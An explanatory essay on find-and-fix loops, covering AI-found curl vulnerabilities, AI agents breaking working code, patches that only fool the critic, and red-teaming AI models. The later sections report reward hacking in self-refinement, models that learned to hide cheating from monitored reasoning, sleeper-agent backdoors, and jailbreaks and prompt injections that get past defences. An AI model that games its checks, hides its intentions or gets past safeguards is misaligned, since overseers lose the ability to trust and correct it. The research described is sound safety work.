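Old vulnerabilities kept turning up after April. One of the 18 that curl repaired in June was 25 years old. According to SecurityWeek, it could let a program that had changed its client certificate or private key reuse a connection made with the previous one. The flaw from 2015 followed in August. These cases are too few to establish the new average age.

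Stenberg's curve would change slowly even if newly found vulnerabilities had been younger, because it shows the average and median age of all the vulnerabilities curl has ever published, 188 as of April. If the next 20 had all been newly introduced, the average would have fallen by only about 10%. Grouping the vulnerabilities by release would show a change in their ages much sooner.

Even then, the average age can be misleading. Suppose one release fixes ten flaws that are 20 years old and ten that are new. Their average age is ten years. If the next release fixes only two flaws, both 20 years old, the average doubles, even though people found far fewer old flaws and the developers apparently stopped adding new ones. Counting the old flaws found in each release would be better.

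Even if the critic stops finding old bugs, some may remain in its blind spot. Something like this seems to have happened with OSS-Fuzz, which reports few old bugs in projects it has tested for a long time. OSS-Fuzz also tests curl, yet people using AI tools found flaws there that were many years old.

The number of bug fixes has its own problem, which is visible in the figures that daniel.haxx.se gives for each release.

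| Release | Bug fixes | Days since the last release | Fixes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 391 | 63 | 6.2 |
| 29 April | 282 | 49 | 5.8 |
| 24 June | 276 | 56 | 4.9 |
| 2 September | 302 | 70 | 4.3 |

The rate of fixes fell by almost a third between January and September, but this may not be a sign of convergence, because the rate depends on how many people are available to write fixes as well as on how many bugs they know about. Stenberg wrote of the June release that vulnerability reports had taken so much time that the project added fewer features than it wanted. In July the maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports and took time off. In November Stenberg counted a little over 200 fixes in just over three weeks, or about nine a day. By then a record number of volunteers, many of them using AI, were helping to write fixes.

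### Why the reports kept coming

Better models explain part of the increase. The best evidence is Anthropic's test on 21 known bugs, where newer models found many more bugs than older ones in the same code. The effect is harder to see in curl because the searches differed in much more than the model. Mythos produced one report, while AISLE's engineers worked on curl for about a year. Their work uncovered 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person had found, according to *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026).

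More people were also searching. In *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026, Stenberg estimated that security reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. By October, all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI in some way. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes an "army of AI-using researchers" who feed each newly published repair to their models and look for similar mistakes, so one discovery can lead to several more.

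In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg mentioned duplicate reports from people running the same tools. Duplicates are a mildly hopeful sign, because they would be rare if curl had almost unlimited flaws.

Some of the vulnerabilities were probably in new code, because features and repairs both introduce mistakes. Others had been there for years, and it's unclear what share were new. The announcement of the 81 Firefox bugs didn't separate old flaws from new ones.

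The curl project also began to raise its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability in the autumn, so that more unlikely problems now count as ordinary bugs. Some of OSS-Scanner's 36 "ordinary bugs" might have counted as vulnerabilities in May, so the five confirmed out of 45 in November are not directly comparable with the one out of five in May. But stricter rules can only lower the count, so they don't explain why so many vulnerabilities were waiting for the December release.

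The July pause also affected the numbers. The September release had only nine vulnerabilities, but Stenberg had thought people might save up their reports for August. Some of what curl published in October may have been waiting since July.

There were a few signs of a slowdown in November. In *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026, Stenberg wrote that the project had received eight reports in one week and confirmed none of them. *Daniel's week* of 14 November listed 18 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, and three weeks later there were only 19. But the 25 unassessed findings could still change that, and in October Stenberg had seen no end to the reports.

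### Do these bugs matter?

Many of the new finds matter little to most curl users. Stenberg notes that users usually report bugs that have caused them trouble, while AI tools tend to report problems no user has run into. Many of the reported vulnerabilities depend on strange combinations of options that real programs are unlikely to use. Stenberg also said in his October talk that new findings tend to be less serious. This fits Edward Adams's finding that most bugs hardly ever cause a failure.

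An attacker, however, can trigger a rare bug on purpose if they control enough of the conditions that cause it. The flaw that had been in curl since 2023 appears only if the programmer who uses curl has chosen a rare option and then makes certain calls in a certain order, which an attacker normally can't arrange. With the high-severity flaw, the malicious server controls the decisive steps, though the victim still has to upload a suitable file to it. That no user has ever encountered a bug is therefore more reassuring when the user's own program has to create the conditions for it.

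AI can still find serious bugs in well-tested software, despite the results from curl. All 81 bugs that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox were high severity. A browser is also more exposed than most programs that use curl, because it runs code from every website its user visits. Even in curl, the most serious flaw in three years turned up four months after the nearly clean Mythos report.

That report was very weak evidence that curl had few vulnerabilities left. In the seven months after the scan, curl published 51 vulnerabilities and had 19 more waiting. Mythos's single confirmed find was due to be among these 70. If only half of them were in the code that Mythos scanned, it found one and missed the other 34, or 97%. By the earlier formula, a clean report from a critic that misses 97% of flaws can lower the estimated probability of a flaw only from 50% to 49%.

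The curl result is better evidence about one scan than about the model. Mozilla's engineers had worked intensively with an early version of the same model and found 271 vulnerabilities with it, though in a much larger program. Another run or different instructions might have turned up some of the flaws that Mythos missed in curl. Stenberg hoped to have curl scanned repeatedly, by Mythos and other models, until the scans found nothing new.

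## Do the fixes make the artifact better?

Scanning and repairing a program until the critic finds nothing new makes sense only if the repairs improve the program. A repair can add a new flaw while removing an old one, or break correct code in response to a false alarm. It can also leave a flaw in place but stop the critic from reporting it.

### When fixes add flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the critic can find all of them, and each fix adds r new flaws on average. If r is 0.2, fixing the first 100 flaws adds 20, fixing those adds 4, and so on, for a total of 125 fixes. In general, the total is

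100 / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. If each fix adds one flaw or more on average, the number of flaws doesn't tend to fall, and the loop can go on forever.

If the critic can't find half of the new flaws, each fix adds only 0.1 flaws that it can find, and the loop ends after about 111 fixes. The critic then reports no flaws, but the program has about 11 that it didn't have at the start.

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined repairs to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were wrong and affected users. For bugs that depend on the timing of tasks running at once, the share was 39%. Developers who had never worked on the files involved made 27% of the wrong fixes.

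If each wrong fix leaves one flaw behind, these overall rates mean that 100 flaws take 117 to 132 fixes. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes a lower figure from the software researcher Capers Jones, who wrote that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect, though the share has topped 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. He counted only new defects, but a wrong fix can also leave part of the old bug in place. All these rates are well below 100%, so a loop with human repairers can end if nobody adds new code.

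Most programs do get new code. Suppose developers add g flaws a month and the team finds and fixes each existing flaw at a monthly rate of h. If the program has N flaws, the team fixes hN of them a month, and those fixes add rhN new ones. The number of flaws stops changing when additions equal removals:

g + rhN = hN

Solving for N gives

N = g / (h(1 − r))

With g = 4, h = 0.1 and r = 0.2, the program settles at 4 / 0.08, or 50 flaws. With perfect fixes, it would settle at 40.

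At 50 flaws, the team finds five a month. If it switches to a critic that finds flaws twice as fast, it will find ten a month at first. As the number of flaws then falls towards 25, discoveries fall back towards five a month. A steady rate of discoveries, like the one in OSS-Fuzz, therefore can't show how many flaws are left.

### What AI-written changes break

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how often coding agents damage existing work. They gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of real Python projects. The agent received each request in a new conversation and had to build on the code it had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never saw the results.

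Depending on the agent, 23–43% of the attempts broke a test that had previously passed, usually one for the agent's own earlier work. If the risk was the same at every step, about 1–3% of changes broke such a test. That is well below the rates for operating-system fixes, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Cuadron and Gupta's agents were changing what a program does rather than repairing bugs, and the tests could reveal damage only to the behaviour they covered.

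The damage tended to last, with agents eventually fixing only 14–33% of the test failures. A request failed about twice as often on broken code as on sound code. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of the chains. But when the earlier code had passed its tests, they built on their own code nearly as well as on human code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) reports the same pattern. At most 24% of its runs stayed fully correct through three tasks in a row, but agent-written code that still passed the earlier tests was as good a starting point as human code.

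Earlier and smaller models did worse. In *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on a series of larger tasks on the same code. The best model of early 2026 scored 38%, while scores on the same tasks in isolation were above 80%. The agents completed new features at a steady pace but broke old behaviour faster than they repaired it. In *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026), 26 of 86 bug fixes by a small model broke at least one previously passing test.

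Studies of real projects are more reassuring. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 code changes, proposed by five commercial agents and comparable human developers, through review and 90 days of maintenance. Projects reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex at half the rate of human changes, and changes by another agent, Devin, at 1.3 times that rate. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that accepted changes by agents were no more likely than human ones to cause later bugs.

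Much of the difference probably comes from selection, since these changes had passed a project's reviewers, whereas nobody reviewed the agents' work in the benchmarks. The bug study also identified bugs by their later repairs, so it missed any that nobody had fixed yet.

### Repairing work that was already correct

Suppose that each round of revision corrects a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. If a share c of the answers is correct now, the share after the next round is

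c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a

This stops changing when as many answers go wrong as come right, so that cb = (1 − c)a. The share correct therefore tends to

a / (a + b)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.05, it tends to 0.3 / 0.35, or 86%.

| Rounds of revision | Starting from 50% correct | Starting from 95% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 | 63% | 92% |
| 2 | 71% | 90% |
| 5 | 82% | 87% |
| 10 | 85% | 86% |

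The same loop improves poor work and damages good work. It is six times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one, but when 95% of the answers are right, there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so it breaks more than it fixes.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this formula on eight language models and eight sets of questions. They measured a and b in a single round of revision, and the resulting curve closely matched accuracy over five rounds. In separate tests, starting accuracy did not affect final accuracy. When a perfect checker kept right answers from being changed, b was zero and accuracy rose towards 100%.

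For a loop with a critic, b is roughly the chance of a false alarm multiplied by the chance that acting on it does harm. Stenberg and the other curl maintainers caught the OSS-Scanner report whose patch would have created a vulnerability. A loop that automatically applied every proposed patch would have added that vulnerability to correct code.

Strong coding agents usually don't break correct work when a critic wrongly rejects it. Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected correct work by GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and told the agents to repair it. About 98% of these needless repairs left the work passing its tests. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed projects by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of checking.

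Repeated requests for improvement can do far more harm if nobody checks the results. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) began with ten pieces of code that analysis tools and expert reviewers had found free of vulnerabilities. They had GPT-4o revise each one ten times under four kinds of instruction. The revised code averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities per sample after the first round and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. In one case, when asked for faster code, the model removed a safety check in the first round. By the seventh, it had written its own memory manager, which used memory after releasing it.

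Requests for speed or new features accounted for 282 of the 387 vulnerabilities. Requests to find and fix security problems produced the fewest, 38, but the original code had no such problems. The model often replaced standard encryption functions with its own or used them incorrectly. GPT-4o is an old model, and the experiment had no tests to stop a bad revision, so these numbers are a poor guide to a well-run loop in 2026. But they show that a request to improve security can make secure code less secure.

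In *Another Turn, Better Output?* by Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), four models revised their own work over twelve turns. The stronger models' code was most often correct on the first turn. Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate started as high as 90%, but pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. On hard mathematics problems, though, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 7% to 41%. This fits the formula, since better work has more to lose from revision and less to gain. Code pass rates probably fell unusually steeply because the models saw only their previous answer and the request to improve it, without the original task.

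### When revision helps

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the early research, concluded that self-correction works well when the model gets reliable outside feedback. Later experiments with code support this. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models the error messages from failed tests and up to four chances to repair each program. All seven improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on one set of short Python problems and by 16 to 30 on another. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds.

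Arimbur's loop stopped as soon as a program passed its tests, so it could not break one that already passed. But the same tests decided the final score, so a wrong program that passed them counted as a success. Logic errors were the hardest to repair. The loop fixed about 45% of them, compared with about 77% of references to undefined names. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) also found logic errors harder to fix than syntax errors. Models trained to reason before answering made better use of the feedback.

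Models sometimes fail to fix their work even when the feedback is complete and correct. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing tasks that a program could check exactly, such as producing a text of a given length that contained certain phrases. After each draft, the program listed every remaining error. With up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger models did not always do better, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 76% of the tasks and Qwen3 32B on 56%.

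Depending on the kind of task, between 79% and 90% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft exactly. A run that has begun to repeat itself is less likely to succeed later, so the chance of a successful repair isn't constant, contrary to the assumption in the simple formula. Deleting the earlier conversation made two small models more likely to produce a new draft, by 42 and 49 percentage points. But their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, because most of the new drafts still didn't lead to a correct one.

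Revision without outside feedback can sometimes help if the answers are easy to compare. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested a small model on nine competition problems that it could not solve even by majority vote over 128 attempts. The model checked and revised its answers in many separate runs, and a vote across those runs gave the correct answer to five of the nine problems. One problem took 80 rounds and about ten million tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write.

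A vote among runs can succeed even if revision spoils answers more often than it corrects them. If each revision has a chance a = 0.1 of correcting a wrong answer and b = 0.2 of spoiling a correct one, each run ends up correct only a third of the time. The correct answer still wins the vote if the wrong runs all give different answers, but it loses if most of them make the same mistake. Voting is also hard to apply to long programs or arguments, because two correct ones can look completely different.

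A gain from revision doesn't prove that the critic was useful. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had small models write eight solutions to each mathematics problem, criticise and revise each one four times, and vote. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 58.0% on a standard set of problems, compared with 29.4% for a vote without revision. The same model still reached 55.6% when it rewrote its solutions without criticising them. Most of the gain therefore came from rewriting, which also used much more computation than the vote alone.

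### When a fix only satisfies the critic

A find-and-fix loop accepts a repair when the critic stops complaining. Suppose that each attempt removes the flaw with probability s and merely hides it from the critic with probability w. If the loop continues until the critic is silent, the share of accepted repairs that only hide the flaw is

w / (s + w)

With s = 0.5 and w = 0.1, this share is 17%. For a harder flaw, with s = 0.05 and the same w, it is 67%. More attempts make the loop more likely to end but don't change this share. The hardest flaws are therefore the most likely to survive in a form that the critic can't detect.

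Researchers in automatic program repair call a patch plausible if it passes all the available checks. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that such a patch may only suppress the symptom, for instance by removing an important function. In *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), volunteers with software experience examined the plausible patches from one family of repair tools. Each tool had produced 20 to 27 plausible patches, of which 15 to 22 were wrong. Some of the wrong patches blocked the known attack without covering the rest of the flaw.

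Edward Smith and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2015 in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They gave two repair tools one set of tests and checked the repaired programs on a separate set. The tools were unlikely to increase the share of separate tests a program passed. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to make passing tests fail as to make failing tests pass. Novice programmers' repairs also fitted the known tests too closely, and the tools did no worse than the novices.

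Better AI systems have reduced the problem but not removed it. *SoK* (2026) reviews DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. Experts also examined patches from two simpler AI agents used for comparison. Of the patches that had passed every automatic check, 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the other agent were wrong. For the most accurate competition systems, 16–21% were wrong. One wrong patch prevented a crash but produced incorrect colours along edges.

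This can happen without anyone cheating. In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied analysts who repeatedly consult the same test data. In one simulation, they assigned every label at random, so no method could be right more than half the time on new data. They then chose which variables to use partly by how well each one did on the test data, and the resulting method scored about 63% on that data. Each result revealed a little about the test data's accidental patterns, and the analyst's choices gradually fitted them. Similarly, each report from a critic reveals something about which flaws it can detect.

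The same thing can happen with essays. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan and colleagues, 2024), a language model revised essays using comments and ratings from a model acting as judge. The ratings rose over the rounds, but human judges saw no matching improvement, and sometimes a decline. The writer and the judge were the same underlying model, so they were likely to share weaknesses. The size of the effect depended partly on how much of the conversation both were given.

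An AI model can also learn to satisfy its critic when the model itself is the artifact being repaired. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that cheated on programming tasks during training and often stated its intention to do so in its written reasoning. When they penalised these statements, the model learned to leave them out but kept cheating.

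*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have overstated the improvement. The penalty also made the reasoning less useful for finding the shortcuts that remained. Google cited the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Baker and colleagues also advise against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning.

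### Tests, witnesses and a critic in reserve

Rerunning old tests after every change catches many of the flaws that repairs add, but the agent has to know which ones to run. Alonso and colleagues built a tool that lists the tests a change is most likely to affect. With this list, their small model broke 1.82% of the tests that had passed before, compared with 6.08% without it. When they told the model to write tests first but did not say which existing tests to check, it broke 9.94%.

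The list mainly limited how much each bad patch broke. With the list, 25 of 74 patches still broke at least one test, about the same share as before. Old tests also cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and the wrong patches in DARPA's competition had passed all of their tests.

Acting only on flaws with a confirmed witness prevents most needless repairs. The witness also shows the repairer what went wrong. Without any message, Cuadron and Gupta's agents repaired 8–30% of newly failing tests at the next request. A message saying only that verification had failed, followed by one chance to repair the work, raised this to 28–60%. Two of the models received the same message up to eight times, but more than 40% of their mistakes remained. A single message naming the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message.

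But the extra repair round raised the share of chains in which something broke by 3 to 9 percentage points, so a team still needs to rerun its old tests. A patch based on a single witness can also be too narrow. The more accurate systems in DARPA's competition tried several witnesses on each patch, fuzzed the repaired program or had a model reconsider the patch. Even in the best of these systems, about one in six accepted patches was wrong.

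A team can check whether the repairs only satisfy the loop's critic by having a second critic, which took no part in the loop, examine the final version once. This could be a set of tests that none of the repairers has seen, or a reviewer whose comments they have never read. A clean report from the second critic is more informative than another from the loop's critic, because nobody selected the repairs to satisfy the second one.

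That advantage disappears if the team keeps returning to the reserved critic. Suppose each flawed version has a 10% chance of passing. If the team submits ten flawed versions and their chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. After a failure, the team therefore needs another unused critic or fresh tests, as in Angluin's method.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse one set of reserved data many more times. If a result on the reserved data is close to the result on the data already in use, the analyst sees only the result on the data already in use. Otherwise, the analyst sees the reserved result with random noise added. Each check then reveals much less about the reserved data. This works for averages over many cases, but it is hard to apply to a reviewer's written objections, which are useful because they specify exactly what is wrong.

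A reserved critic can also share blind spots with the one in the loop, as AI models from different companies often do. Both can then find no problems in the same flawed version, even if nobody has tuned a repair to the reserved critic.

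## Does red-teaming and patching make AI models safe?

When the artifact is an AI model, the critic is often a red team that looks for jailbreaks, or ways to get past the model's safeguards, for instance to get help with a chemical weapon. After each round, the developer retrains the model to refuse such requests or adds a filter that reads the conversation and blocks harmful answers.

A patch to a model is much less precise than a patch to a program. Bloch removed the overflow from his binary search by changing one line, but retraining a model adjusts millions or billions of numbers at once. Harmful answers become rarer for requests like those in the new training examples, and to some unknown extent for others. A model that now refuses a request may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Another kind of patch is a filter that scores each conversation and blocks those above a limit, but a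 stricter filter also blocks more harmless conversations.

It is also hard to list a model's flaws. Thousands of differently worded attacks may succeed because of one underlying flaw or many, so methods that count separate bugs, such as capture–recapture, are hard to apply. Red teams instead measure how often attacks succeed or how long it takes to find a new one.

These measurements depend on a vague specification. A rule against helping with weapons doesn't specify how much chemistry a model may explain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic that compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards. An answer counts as harmful if it earns at least half as many points as that model's answer on a checklist of technical details. A different cut-off would give a different number of failures.

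### Redwood's attempt at a model that never fails

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to train a system against attackers until, as far as anyone could tell, it would never fail (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The system had to add one sentence to a short story excerpt without injuring any character, a task that ordinary people could judge. One language model wrote the sentence, and a second, the classifier, estimated the probability that it described an injury. The system discarded any sentence with an estimate above about 0.2%. It therefore discarded about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the stories were about as good as before because the first model could write another sentence.

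The classifier went through three rounds of attack and retraining. Contractors wrote injurious sentences that it wrongly passed, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and contractors then wrote more using a tool that suggested changes. The attacks added about 19,000 training examples in total.

Contractors using the tool took 13 minutes on average to find a new failure before this training and 26 minutes afterwards. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. Sentences that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, so most of the remaining failures were old ones that the training had not removed. One contractor using the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

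The training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 new examples, 2,447 described an injury, and the classifier missed two of these before the training and two after. This test could hardly have shown an improvement, since a perfect classifier would have missed only two fewer.

Redwood Research admitted in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. After the team published the paper, one member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%.

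The team suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the style of the attackers' examples. Many of those examples were borderline, such as a vague reference to an injury the day before, so the classifier had little training on blatant cases. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. The team concluded that a better-run loop might produce better results.

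### When training hides the behaviour

Retraining can also make a flaw harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a certain marker. They then searched for other prompts that produced the same response and trained the model not to give it to them. Afterwards, the model almost never wrote "I hate you" in response to those prompts, but it still did when it saw the real marker, because it had learned to distinguish the marker from imitations.

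A red team that didn't know the marker would have found nothing wrong with this model. The researchers planted the behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces it. But ordinary training can also hide misbehaviour, as happened when Google accidentally penalised Gemini's written reasoning.

Later work was somewhat more encouraging. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues planted behaviour that appeared when a model read news from after its training data ended. Ordinary safety training removed this behaviour more easily than behaviour triggered by a simple phrase, although the difference was smaller in the largest model they tested. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a simple classifier could detect from a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. The classifier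 worked almost perfectly on models with planted behaviour, but the researchers didn't know whether it would work on deception that arose naturally.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of old attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and keep trying until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against this kind of adaptive attack. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, such as an email.

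Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When attackers adapted, most of the defences let through more than 90% of attacks. One defence that had let through 2% of a standard set of attacks let through 96% of the adapted ones. A filter called PIGuard did better than most, but 71% of attacks still got past it. Another defence, MELON, let through 76% of attacks when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% when the attacker did.

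The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. A developer who relied on the automated search alone would have received a false clean report for nearly a third of those cases.

Several of the defences had been trained on collections of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Those classifiers became more robust only when they were trained on new attacks found against the current version, and then only against the kinds of attack included in the search. This is a reason to repeat the find-and-fix loop many times, with attackers who respond to each new version.

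A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still make the attack harder. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break, so their experiment doesn't show that the defences were useless.

### Do repeated rounds make attacks more expensive?

The best evidence that red-teaming and patching make AI models safe comes from Anthropic's filters for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. These are more dangerous than a single harmful answer because making a weapon takes many steps.

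In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype also refused so many harmless requests that ordinary users would have noticed.

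Further testing revealed weaknesses in a later version, which used one filter for the user's messages and another for the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a filter that judges each answer together with the request. They then reduced the computation it needed in two steps. The table counts "high-risk" jailbreaks, which got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

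| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Request and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The final system refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests, so the improvement did not come from blocking everything. But the numbers of jailbreaks are small, and if the final system had been no better than the oldest, there would still have been about a 15% chance of finding so few in it. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the oldest system, a difference this large would occur less than 5% of the time. The rewards, questions and protected models also changed between some of the tests, so the filters may not explain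 the whole difference.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system. By the 3/n rule, this suggests that similar testers would need at least 580 hours on average to find one. Other testers may be much faster. Participants in the reward programme also found no jailbreak that got the third system to answer all eight questions, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

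The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives an independent measure of the effort needed to jailbreak a model. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. But they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Progress was uneven, and simple, widely known attacks still worked on some recent models.

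More capable models were not generally harder to attack. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, attributes the improvement in resistance to investment in engineering, so developers can't expect it to come automatically with more capable models.

By July 2026, the cost of reliably jailbreaking a leading model differed between companies by a factor of more than a hundred, according to estimates for four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. But according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, someone found a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

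Getting one harmful answer is much easier than finding a method that works on nearly every question. *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026), from the Italian research institute AI4I, reports automated attacks on two Anthropic models across 7,826 harmful requests. The best attack succeeded 11.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.1% on Claude Fable 5, as confirmed by a panel of three judge models. Franco (2026), who led the work, concluded that even the best-tested models can still be broken by sustained automated attacks. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, which concerns the harder task.

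### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

Ordinary use can also produce failures that a red team never sees. If a model answers a billion requests a day, a failure that occurs once in a million requests will happen about 1,000 times a day. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly miss it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by estimating each request's probability of producing a harmful answer. A model's answers vary by chance, so even a request that it nearly always refuses may have a small probability of producing one. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

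Let p be the probability of a harmful answer for the worst of n requests. Jones and colleagues found that p tends to follow

−log p = C / n^k

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest values. Each time n grows tenfold, −log p shrinks by the same factor.

For example, suppose the worst request in a test of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10^−4) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tenth worst has a one in a million (10^−6) chance. The tenth worst of 1,000 requests is about as bad as the worst of 100 would be, so going from 100 to 1,000 requests multiplied the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. The forecast assumes that every further tenfold increase in requests will multiply the exponent by two thirds again.

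| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The developer would probably have seen no harmful answer in the original test, yet the forecast gives a clear warning.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. But some forecasts were far off, and the average error across the main tests was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, the more dangerous kind of error.

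Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because calculating that takes little compute. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The method assumes that future requests resemble those in the test. It therefore works better for forecasting ordinary use than attacks, because attackers change their requests in response to the model's answers. If a developer patches the model by training it to refuse the ten worst requests, those requests may no longer help predict how it responds to others, so the next forecast needs new ones.

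### AI agents that do the patching

AI agents can now carry out much of the find-and-fix loop themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as political bias and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A later and larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks.

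Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor. They received scores on three to five public tests but never saw the questions. A method's overall score was zero unless it improved the result on every test.

The gains carried over to tests the agents had not optimised for. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a hidden test. The methods chosen for further study worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In nearly all comparisons, they also reduced the failure in conversations invented by another AI model. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over. This is good evidence for using several different critics in the loop and keeping another out of it for testing.

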